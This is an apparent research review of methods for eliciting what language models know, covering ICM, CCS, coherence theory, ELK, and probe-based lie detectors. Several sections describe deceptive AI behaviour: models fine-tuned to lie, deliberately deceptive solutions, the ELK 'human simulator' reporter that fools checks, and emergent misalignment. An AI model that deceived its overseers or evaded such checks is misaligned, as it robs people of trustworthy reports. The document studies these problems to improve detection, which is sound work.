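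Part of the original gap may also have come from a formatting problem. The ICM prompts ended with a space. Llama models usually treat a space as the beginning of the next word, so after a stray space they tend to predict a number. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly without examples and more with randomly labelled ones. On author gender, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% accuracy without examples and 78% with correct ones, compared with about 65% and 80% originally, which reduces the gap from 15 points to 3. The researchers aren't sure that formatting explains the whole difference.

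### Trouble reproducing the results

Shrivastava and colleagues also ran ICM's official code on two datasets, after confirming the settings with its developers. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On author gender, it reached about 65% and slowly fell to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. However, one of ICM's developers had independently reproduced the original findings with different code and a Claude 3.5 Haiku base model. The method can evidently work, but the published code doesn't work reliably.

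Correct labels also outperform simple label-free methods when the training set is larger. The original experiments used roughly 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained around 10 percentage points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues think a larger training set teaches the model new things instead of only bringing out what it already knows. They didn't test ICM at that size, so it might do better than the simple methods.

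The tests themselves were also favourable. Bootstrapping, which Canavan and colleagues used as a cheaper substitute for ICM, became unreliable on their harder datasets.

### How correct labels leaked into TruthfulQA

The TruthfulQA result has another problem. Each question comes with several possible answers, and ICM's rule was supposed to require only that different answers can't both be true. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the experiments instead built the rule from the correct labels, so the search had to give any two answers the same label if their correct labels matched and opposite labels if they didn't.

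Without the rule, six answers to a question can be marked true or false in 2⁶ = 64 ways. If some are true and some are false, the rule leaves only the correct marking and its exact reverse. A model's confident label for one answer then determines the other five.

For example, one question is about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government. London, Rome and Moscow are among the answers that have the same correct label, so a model that can identify London as a capital can reject the whole group without any information about the others. The answers also contradict one another, so marking them all true looks implausible from the start.

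The leak probably doesn't explain most of ICM's success on TruthfulQA, since removing the rule, which also removes the leak, lowered accuracy only moderately. But the leak makes the comparison with correct labels unfair, because ICM received some information from those labels. It also weakens the comparison with CCS, which didn't use the rule.

### Coherence as compression

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why methods like ICM work. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁ to aₖ as

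χ = log₂ p(a₁) + log₂ p(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ p(aₖ | a₁, …, aₖ₋₁).

By the ordinary rules of probability, this is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set. Its negative is the answers' description length, the number of bits an ideal code would need to record them. Answers that all follow from a few principles take fewer bits than unrelated ones, so maximising coherence means looking for the most compressible set.

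In their example, 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody has it on only one of them. The other 70% choose mustard or something else for burgers and ketchup or something else for fries, with each of the four combinations equally common at 17.5%. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers (35% against 30%), and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination, so it takes fewer bits to record (1.74) than mustard and ketchup (2.51).

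ICM's score differs slightly because it predicts each answer from all the others, including later ones. This can favour answers that support each other but are improbable as a whole. Suppose only 1% of people had mayonnaise on both, and still nobody had it on just one. Each mayonnaise answer would then predict the other with certainty, so mutual predictability would be at its maximum of zero, while coherence would be −6.6 bits, far below the −2.0 of mustard and ketchup. Qiu and colleagues argue that the two scores nearly coincide when there are many questions and each answer depends only weakly on the others. They also point out that philosophers have worried about circularity when beliefs support one another in both directions.

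### What the accuracy theorem guarantees

Coherence can be tied to accuracy if some correct answers are available. Suppose there are N of them, for randomly chosen questions. With probability at least 1 − δ, a set's accuracy on those N questions differs from its accuracy on all the questions by no more than

√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

For a set that takes 100 bits to describe and δ = 5%, the limit is 32 percentage points with 1,000 known correct answers and 10 points with 10,000. A short description makes it less likely that a good score on the known answers is luck, but it guarantees nothing when no answers are known.

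The main theorem concerns someone who picks the set with the highest accuracy on the N questions minus this penalty. Description length depends on a prior P, which assigns a probability to every possible set of answers, and the theorem asks which prior is best. Let L = log₂(1/δ), and let Q be any distribution over sets of answers. If L is much larger than the average description length, then with probability at least 1 − δ the accuracy of the chosen set is at least about

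E_Q[accuracy] − √(2L/N) − √(2/(NL)) × (H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)).

E_Q is the average over Q, the entropy H(Q) measures how spread out Q is, and KL(Q‖P) measures how poorly P approximates Q. (The published formula has the opposite sign on H(Q), but the proof implies the sign shown here, and the difference doesn't affect the choice of prior.) If real answers come from Q, the guarantee is strongest when P is as close to Q as possible. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the closest approximation available because it has learned from the largest sample of human text.

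The theorem applies only to extremely unlikely outcomes. Suppose answers take 100 bits on average and L is 1,000, so δ is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Even with 200,000 correct answers, the first penalty is 10 percentage points. The second, the only one that depends on the prior, is 1 point, so a prior that halved the description length would improve the guarantee by half a point. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that raising a worst-case guarantee doesn't make a method the best in practice, and they haven't compared their method with other ways of penalising complicated answers.

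The theorem also doesn't cover ICM, because ICM is given no correct answers for the task. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising coherence alone can have much the same effect, since a pretrained model already reflects the text it learned from, and that text takes the place of labels. The same search on an untrained network would still find coherent answers, but nothing would connect them to the world.

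### Where the theory predicts failure

Coherence should favour the truth only if the pretrained model already leans towards it. Qiu and colleagues require that the correct answers, taken together, have a shorter description in bits than a typical set of answers drawn from the model. This condition can hold even if the model is wrong about individual questions, because true answers to other questions can outweigh the mistakes. If it fails, the search may settle on a coherent but false set of answers. They expect most false belief systems, such as conspiracy theories, to conflict with too much of what the model has read, but they leave open whether pretraining is enough to single out one best set.

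They also predict problems when the unlabelled questions concentrate on a subject that pretraining barely covered. The questions can then outweigh the little evidence the model has, and adding more questions makes the problems worse.

Pushing coherence too far can also do damage. In one experiment, a one-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 GSM8K problems based on its other answers. Accuracy rose from 25% to 36% after 40 rounds. Taking the best round from each run gave an average of 46%, but picking that round requires an answer key. Some earlier runs had collapsed, so the researchers had to draw half of the new answers using the original prompt.

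In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku revised its answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions for 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, and the model ended up describing photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". Qiu and colleagues call this example lightly cherry-picked, and it concerns style rather than accuracy, but it shows that answers can become more alike for reasons unrelated to truth.

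Coherence did help a weak judge in a third experiment. GPT-5 wrote both honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to hard mathematics problems. A model with 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored each solution alone. But honest solutions to related problems helped predict one another more than deceptive ones did. The deceptive solutions came from a prompt asking for convincing errors, so the result may not apply to models that have learned to deceive.

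### Moral judgements and the opinions of groups

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, later tested ICM on moral questions, where an answer counts as correct if it matches people's judgements. On Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements, ICM reached at least 81% accuracy with all four models tested. On ETHICS, which covers several moral theories, results varied by theory. With Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 67% to 96% on common-sense morality but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant.

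They also checked whether models affirm human rights for 213 groups of people. ICM's labels failed to do so in 4.1% of cases, compared with 12.0% for the pretrained models and 9.9% for chat models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test counts only failures to affirm a right as errors. Marking everything "true" would therefore give a perfect score, and mutual predictability favours giving everything the same label. Some statements also say that a group has a right, not that it should have it, so a model could reject them on factual grounds.

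*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used ICM to predict what particular groups think. The search labelled survey questions as a given country or political group would answer them, and the labelled questions then served as examples for predicting that group's other answers. On a survey covering 13 countries, accuracy was 71.7% with ICM's labels and 71.2% with the real answers. On American political surveys, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. With equally accurate but less coherent labels, prediction accuracy was about 8 points lower on both.

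Some failures don't show in the averages. ICM did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria or Russia, and it made those for Brazil worse. It also lowered the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B, the smallest model tested, on three of four datasets. Mahbub and colleagues suspect that the model's training text represents some populations poorly.

Supplying a few real answers improved accuracy. For Nigeria, the researchers ran four searches on different parts of the data and, in each, fixed one label to the real answer, choosing the question on which ICM was least confident. Accuracy on the other questions rose by more than 30 points, to 70%. Fixing the labels of randomly chosen questions instead gave 42%. These figures come from a single random seed, so they are imprecise. Without the real answers, the search had found an account of Nigerian opinion that was more coherent but further from what Nigerians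 think.

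## Can further conditions separate what a model knows from what others believe?

CCS tests whether answers respect negation, and internal coherence maximization adds a few logical rules. If features other than truth pass these tests, stricter tests might exclude them until only truth remains. However, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* argues that stricter tests would probably exclude trivial features such as "Banana" and "Shed", but not the beliefs of people and groups that a model can simulate.

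### A believer who breaks no rules

Representing what writers believe helps a model predict what they write. For example, a flat-earther and a physicist will give different explanations of why ships disappear over the horizon.

Let B(s) be 1 if a certain person believes statement s and 0 if not. If this person has an opinion on every statement and never contradicts themselves, then

B(not s) = 1 − B(s)

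B(s and t) = B(s) × B(t).

Truth obeys the same two equations. Every other rule for combining statements with "not", "and", "or" and "if" follows from them, so adding more such rules can't exclude the person's beliefs. The laws of probability can't either if the person's degrees of belief obey them.

The argument has three premises: models represent such believers, the believers' opinions are complete and coherent, and a search will find these opinions as easily as it finds the truth.

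Real people's beliefs are often incomplete or incoherent. Someone who has never thought about a question believes neither answer, which breaks the negation rule. Groups can break other rules even when each member is consistent, as in this example with three engineers.

| | The bridge is old | The bridge is safe | The bridge is old and safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | True | True | True |
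| Second engineer | True | False | False |
| Third engineer | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

The majority view respects negation but breaks the rule for "and", so a stricter search could exclude "what most engineers think" where CCS could not. But a single believer's opinions could still pass the search, since they only need to be complete and coherent on the questions in the dataset. A model might also represent what a person would conclude after careful thought, which is probably more coherent than what the person actually says.

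There is good evidence that models represent other people's beliefs at least briefly. Psychologists test this ability in children with false-belief stories. In one such story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Anne then moves it to a box, but Sally still thinks it is in the basket. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, a 2024 study trained linear probes on Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B as they processed such stories. Separate probes could decode what the main character believed and what was true. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) obtained similar results with models that process images as well as text.

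A model doesn't need a complete set of Sally's beliefs to track where she thinks a marble is. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) attributes success on a false-belief task to general mechanisms for detecting divergence. If that is right, a model might store the facts, represent that Sally's view differs from them, and compute the details only when needed. A probe searching across thousands of unrelated questions would then find no single "Sally believes this" feature.

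The remaining premise, that what others believe is as easy to find as the truth, holds for some prompts. On these prompts, label-free probes followed the stated opinion of a character named Alice instead of the correct answer, although they may only have detected matching words.

### True, believed, or both

*Still no lie detector for language models* argues more generally that coherence can't isolate truth. Let x be any statement and P any property of it, such as being commonly believed. The laws of probability guarantee that

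Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x or not P) = 1.

The paper concludes that a probe could satisfy the consistency condition by tracking whether a statement is "true and commonly believed". It argues that checking all the laws of probability would exclude some properties but would not come close to isolating truth.

The equation doesn't quite establish this for CCS, because the two statements in a contrast pair are x and its negation. Suppose most people wrongly think that bats are blind. A probe for "true and commonly believed" scores "Bats can see" as 0, because few people believe it, and "Bats can't see" as 0, because it is false. The consistency loss is 1, the highest possible. A probe for "commonly believed" scores the two statements 0 and 1, with no loss. So the condition excludes this mixture of truth and belief, but not belief alone.

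The paper's experiments show a simpler failure. The researchers used CCS to train probes on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters, using simple sentences such as "The earth orbits the sun" and their negations. The probes reached very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013, but were only 50% to 57% accurate. In the last layer, they gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although about half of each group were true, so they had mostly learned to detect the word "not". Subtracting each group's average makes the groups hard for a linear probe to separate, but these probes had a hidden layer of 100 units and could still do it.

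Labels did not fix the problem. Probes trained with labels on affirmative sentences about other subjects were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts but only 37% to 41% accurate on the negated versions. Adding the affirmative versions and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to between 53% and 60%. According to the paper, people can only label statements whose truth they can establish. On such statements, "true" coincides almost perfectly with "accepted by scientists" or "easy to verify online", so labels, like consistency, may not distinguish truth from these other properties.

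### Coherent stories and new observations

The alternative systems objection in philosophy rests on the same difficulty. A careful novelist can write a consistent history of a country that never existed. Adding more logical rules would make this harder but not impossible.

In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), Laurence BonJour replied by requiring input from observation. Some beliefs, such as the belief that there is a red book on the desk, simply occur to us when we look. A system of beliefs can justify claims about the world only if it implies that many such beliefs are probably true and keeps gaining new ones. New observations would soon contradict most invented stories, so a system that stays coherent for years as observations are added is probably close to the truth. Critics answered that a person would first need to know which beliefs arose from observation, and on BonJour's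 theory that knowledge would have to come from coherence too. BonJour later abandoned coherentism.

The requirement is harder to apply to a probe, because a dataset of activations is fixed and no new observation can contradict a simulated flat-earther. The model was also trained on flat-earthers' explanations of ships, eclipses and satellite photographs, and can extend them to new cases.

### How many believers are there?

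Burns anticipated the problem in 2022 and thought it solvable. On a random question, a model might benefit from representing whether an answer is true and whether a typical person would think it is. It would gain little from representing whether Bill Gates would agree, unless the prompt mentioned him. If so, only a few truth-like features are consistently present, and a method like CCS could find them one by one, each time looking for a feature uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Burns guessed that choosing among them would take one to three bits of information. He thought even ten bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 candidates, would be manageable.

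Burns also proposed a way to choose between the features without labels, using questions that are too hard for people but not for a very capable model. On these questions, the feature for "what a person would say" should be close to 50%, while the feature for the model's own view should be close to 0% or 100%. This works only if people are unsure when they don't know the answer. It would fail for people who are confident but wrong, such as the person watching the doctored footage of the diamond or a conspiracy theorist.

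*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* disagrees that the list will be short. Models can represent a great many features, and representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, famous people and followers of various superstitions would help them predict internet text. Neither side has counted such features. The number may also depend on the prompt, since a feature absent for most questions can become prominent once a text mentions a particular person.

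Even a short list may be hard to narrow down, because most believers are right about most things. If a believer is wrong on 2% of questions, the chance that 50 randomly chosen labels miss all of these errors is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. Labels on disputed questions would be far more informative, but people often find those questions the hardest to label.

### Translating or simulating

The two reporters in the diamond story are a special case of this problem. One is honest, and Christiano and colleagues call it the direct translator. The other answers as a human viewer would, and they call it the human simulator. Scenes that people can check don't separate the two, so Christiano and colleagues looked for other reasons why training might favour the direct translator.

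One idea is to penalise complexity. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons, while the translator only needs a mapping from human concepts such as "diamond" to the prediction model's variables. But this mapping gets longer as the prediction model becomes more complicated, while the model of the person stays the same size. If the prediction model tracks individual atoms, the simulator may be simpler. A penalty on computing time faces a similar difficulty, though the translator has some advantage because it can reuse the prediction model's computations.

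Christiano and colleagues then considered using consistency checks to make simulation require more computation. A simulator processes each scene separately. If training compares answers across randomly chosen groups of scenes, the simulator must produce answers that also fit many scenes it isn't currently processing, and answering honestly might become the least computationally demanding way to stay consistent. Their counterexample is that the computation needed to fool the checkers depends mostly on the checkers, so with a sufficiently complicated prediction model, simulation would again take less computation than translation.

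They also considered getting better labels by having a trusted person tamper with the vault and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The trusted person exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong. A reporter that checks all 100 flaws gets it right, but it would still miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands.

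Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary with the prediction model's internal state. In the counterexample, the reporter uses that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the footage. Its answers vary as required, and they are consistent with each other and with everything a person can observe. The alternative systems objection therefore still applies when answers must also fit observations.

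### Models that make mistakes for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a probe tracks the truth or a character's answers when a model has learned to give both. They fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic error when it mentioned Bob. In arithmetic, for instance, Bob accepts sums whose first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78.

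They trained probes on easy questions in Alice's prompts and tested them on hard questions in Bob's. The training data did not settle what the probe should learn, because in Alice's prompts the correct answer and the model's output were the same. The score is the share of a gap that a probe closes:

(AUROC − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53).

Here 0.53 is the average result for a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and 0.87 is the average for a probe trained and tested with Alice.

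| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions (%) | Trained on all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with labels, on contrast pairs | 75 | – |
| CCS | 54 | 15 |
| Top principal component | 54 | 36 |

The labelled probe recovered most of the correct answers from prompts in which the model gave wrong ones. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's upcoming answer instead. CCS and the top principal component rarely switched to Bob's answers, which is a useful inductive bias, but both did much worse when trained on all the questions. Using unlabelled data is supposed to be their main advantage, so Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods don't benefit directly from being unsupervised.

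Easy labels worked here partly because Bob makes mistakes on easy questions as well as hard ones, so the labels can distinguish his answers from the truth. A human simulator is right about everything people can check and makes mistakes only on questions they can't, so the experiment doesn't show that easy labels would exclude it.

### Flat-earthers and phrenologists

More recent tests use characters with whole systems of false belief. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions as 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a phrenologist and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They collected 8,916 true and false answers and tested whether earlier probes, most of them trained with labels, could tell the true answers from the false ones.

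At first, each true answer came from the ordinary assistant and each false one from a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. The researchers then placed both answers after the same character's prompt. To test truth against following instructions, they also asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets and offered "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, and "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, where a score below 0.5 means the probe ranked false answers above true ones.

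| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Simple statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its training data included questions where the prompt ordered a false answer, so obeying the prompt conflicted with telling the truth. The perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising, but the probe also did well on flat-earthers, which its training data didn't include. A few well-chosen labels can evidently rule out a whole class of wrong features, though they may not rule out every wrong feature. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you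 lie?" probe was nearly perfect when truth conflicted with obedience, with a character's private belief or with the more likely answer, but it scored only 0.171 with the characters' prompts.

von Klinski and colleagues define the model's own belief as what the ordinary assistant consistently says, and they kept only questions that it answers correctly. In their data, the model's belief, the truth and the view of a well-informed person are always the same. Their probe can tell a flat-earther from a well-informed person, but nobody knows which it would follow if the model knew something that well-informed people did not.

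### When training changes the belief

Role-play may be an easy case because it leaves the model's representation of the facts largely unchanged. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) measured this with historical figures such as Darwin in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They calibrated truth probes so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1, then applied the probes to false claims that people of the period would have accepted. Prompting made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time but barely changed the probe scores. Fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the scores by only 0.05, and the model defended the claims only 14% of the time when challenged.

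A more thorough method, which trains a model on a description of the character's outlook and on its own reflections in character, raised the scores by 0.12, and the model then defended the claims 62% of the time. The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. This training raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may track something related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. A higher score could therefore mean that the model's beliefs have changed or that the probe now tracks the character's beliefs.

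*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. The hidden beliefs appeared in the models' written reasoning and carried over to other tasks. Detectors that read activations did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. The best detector was another model that judged the written reasoning. Its accuracy was 82%, with lies and honest answers weighted equally, but it did best partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning.

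### Which belief does the work?

A probe's output can be accurate without being the model's belief. *Still no lie detector for language models* gives the example of a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster does very well by predicting the opposite of whatever the uncle says. These forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's views, but he doesn't believe them, since he trades on his own predictions. The paper therefore adds the condition that the model must use the representation to do its task.

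Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by changing it and checking whether the output changes. In the 2024 study of false-belief stories, shifting activations along the probes' directions changed the models' performance, even on tasks the probes were not trained on. But this shows only that the features for beliefs affect the answers. A model needs Sally's belief to say where she will look for the marble and the facts to say where it is, so features for either can pass the test.

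A causal test would work better in the vault than on a language model. The vault's prediction model forecasts footage, which depends on the tampering and not on what a viewer thinks. Changing the feature for tampering should therefore change the forecast, while changing the feature for the viewer's opinion should not. A language model forecasts what people write, which depends directly on what they believe and only indirectly on the facts. To separate facts from beliefs, a test would need text whose content doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as the output of a program whose author expected a different result.
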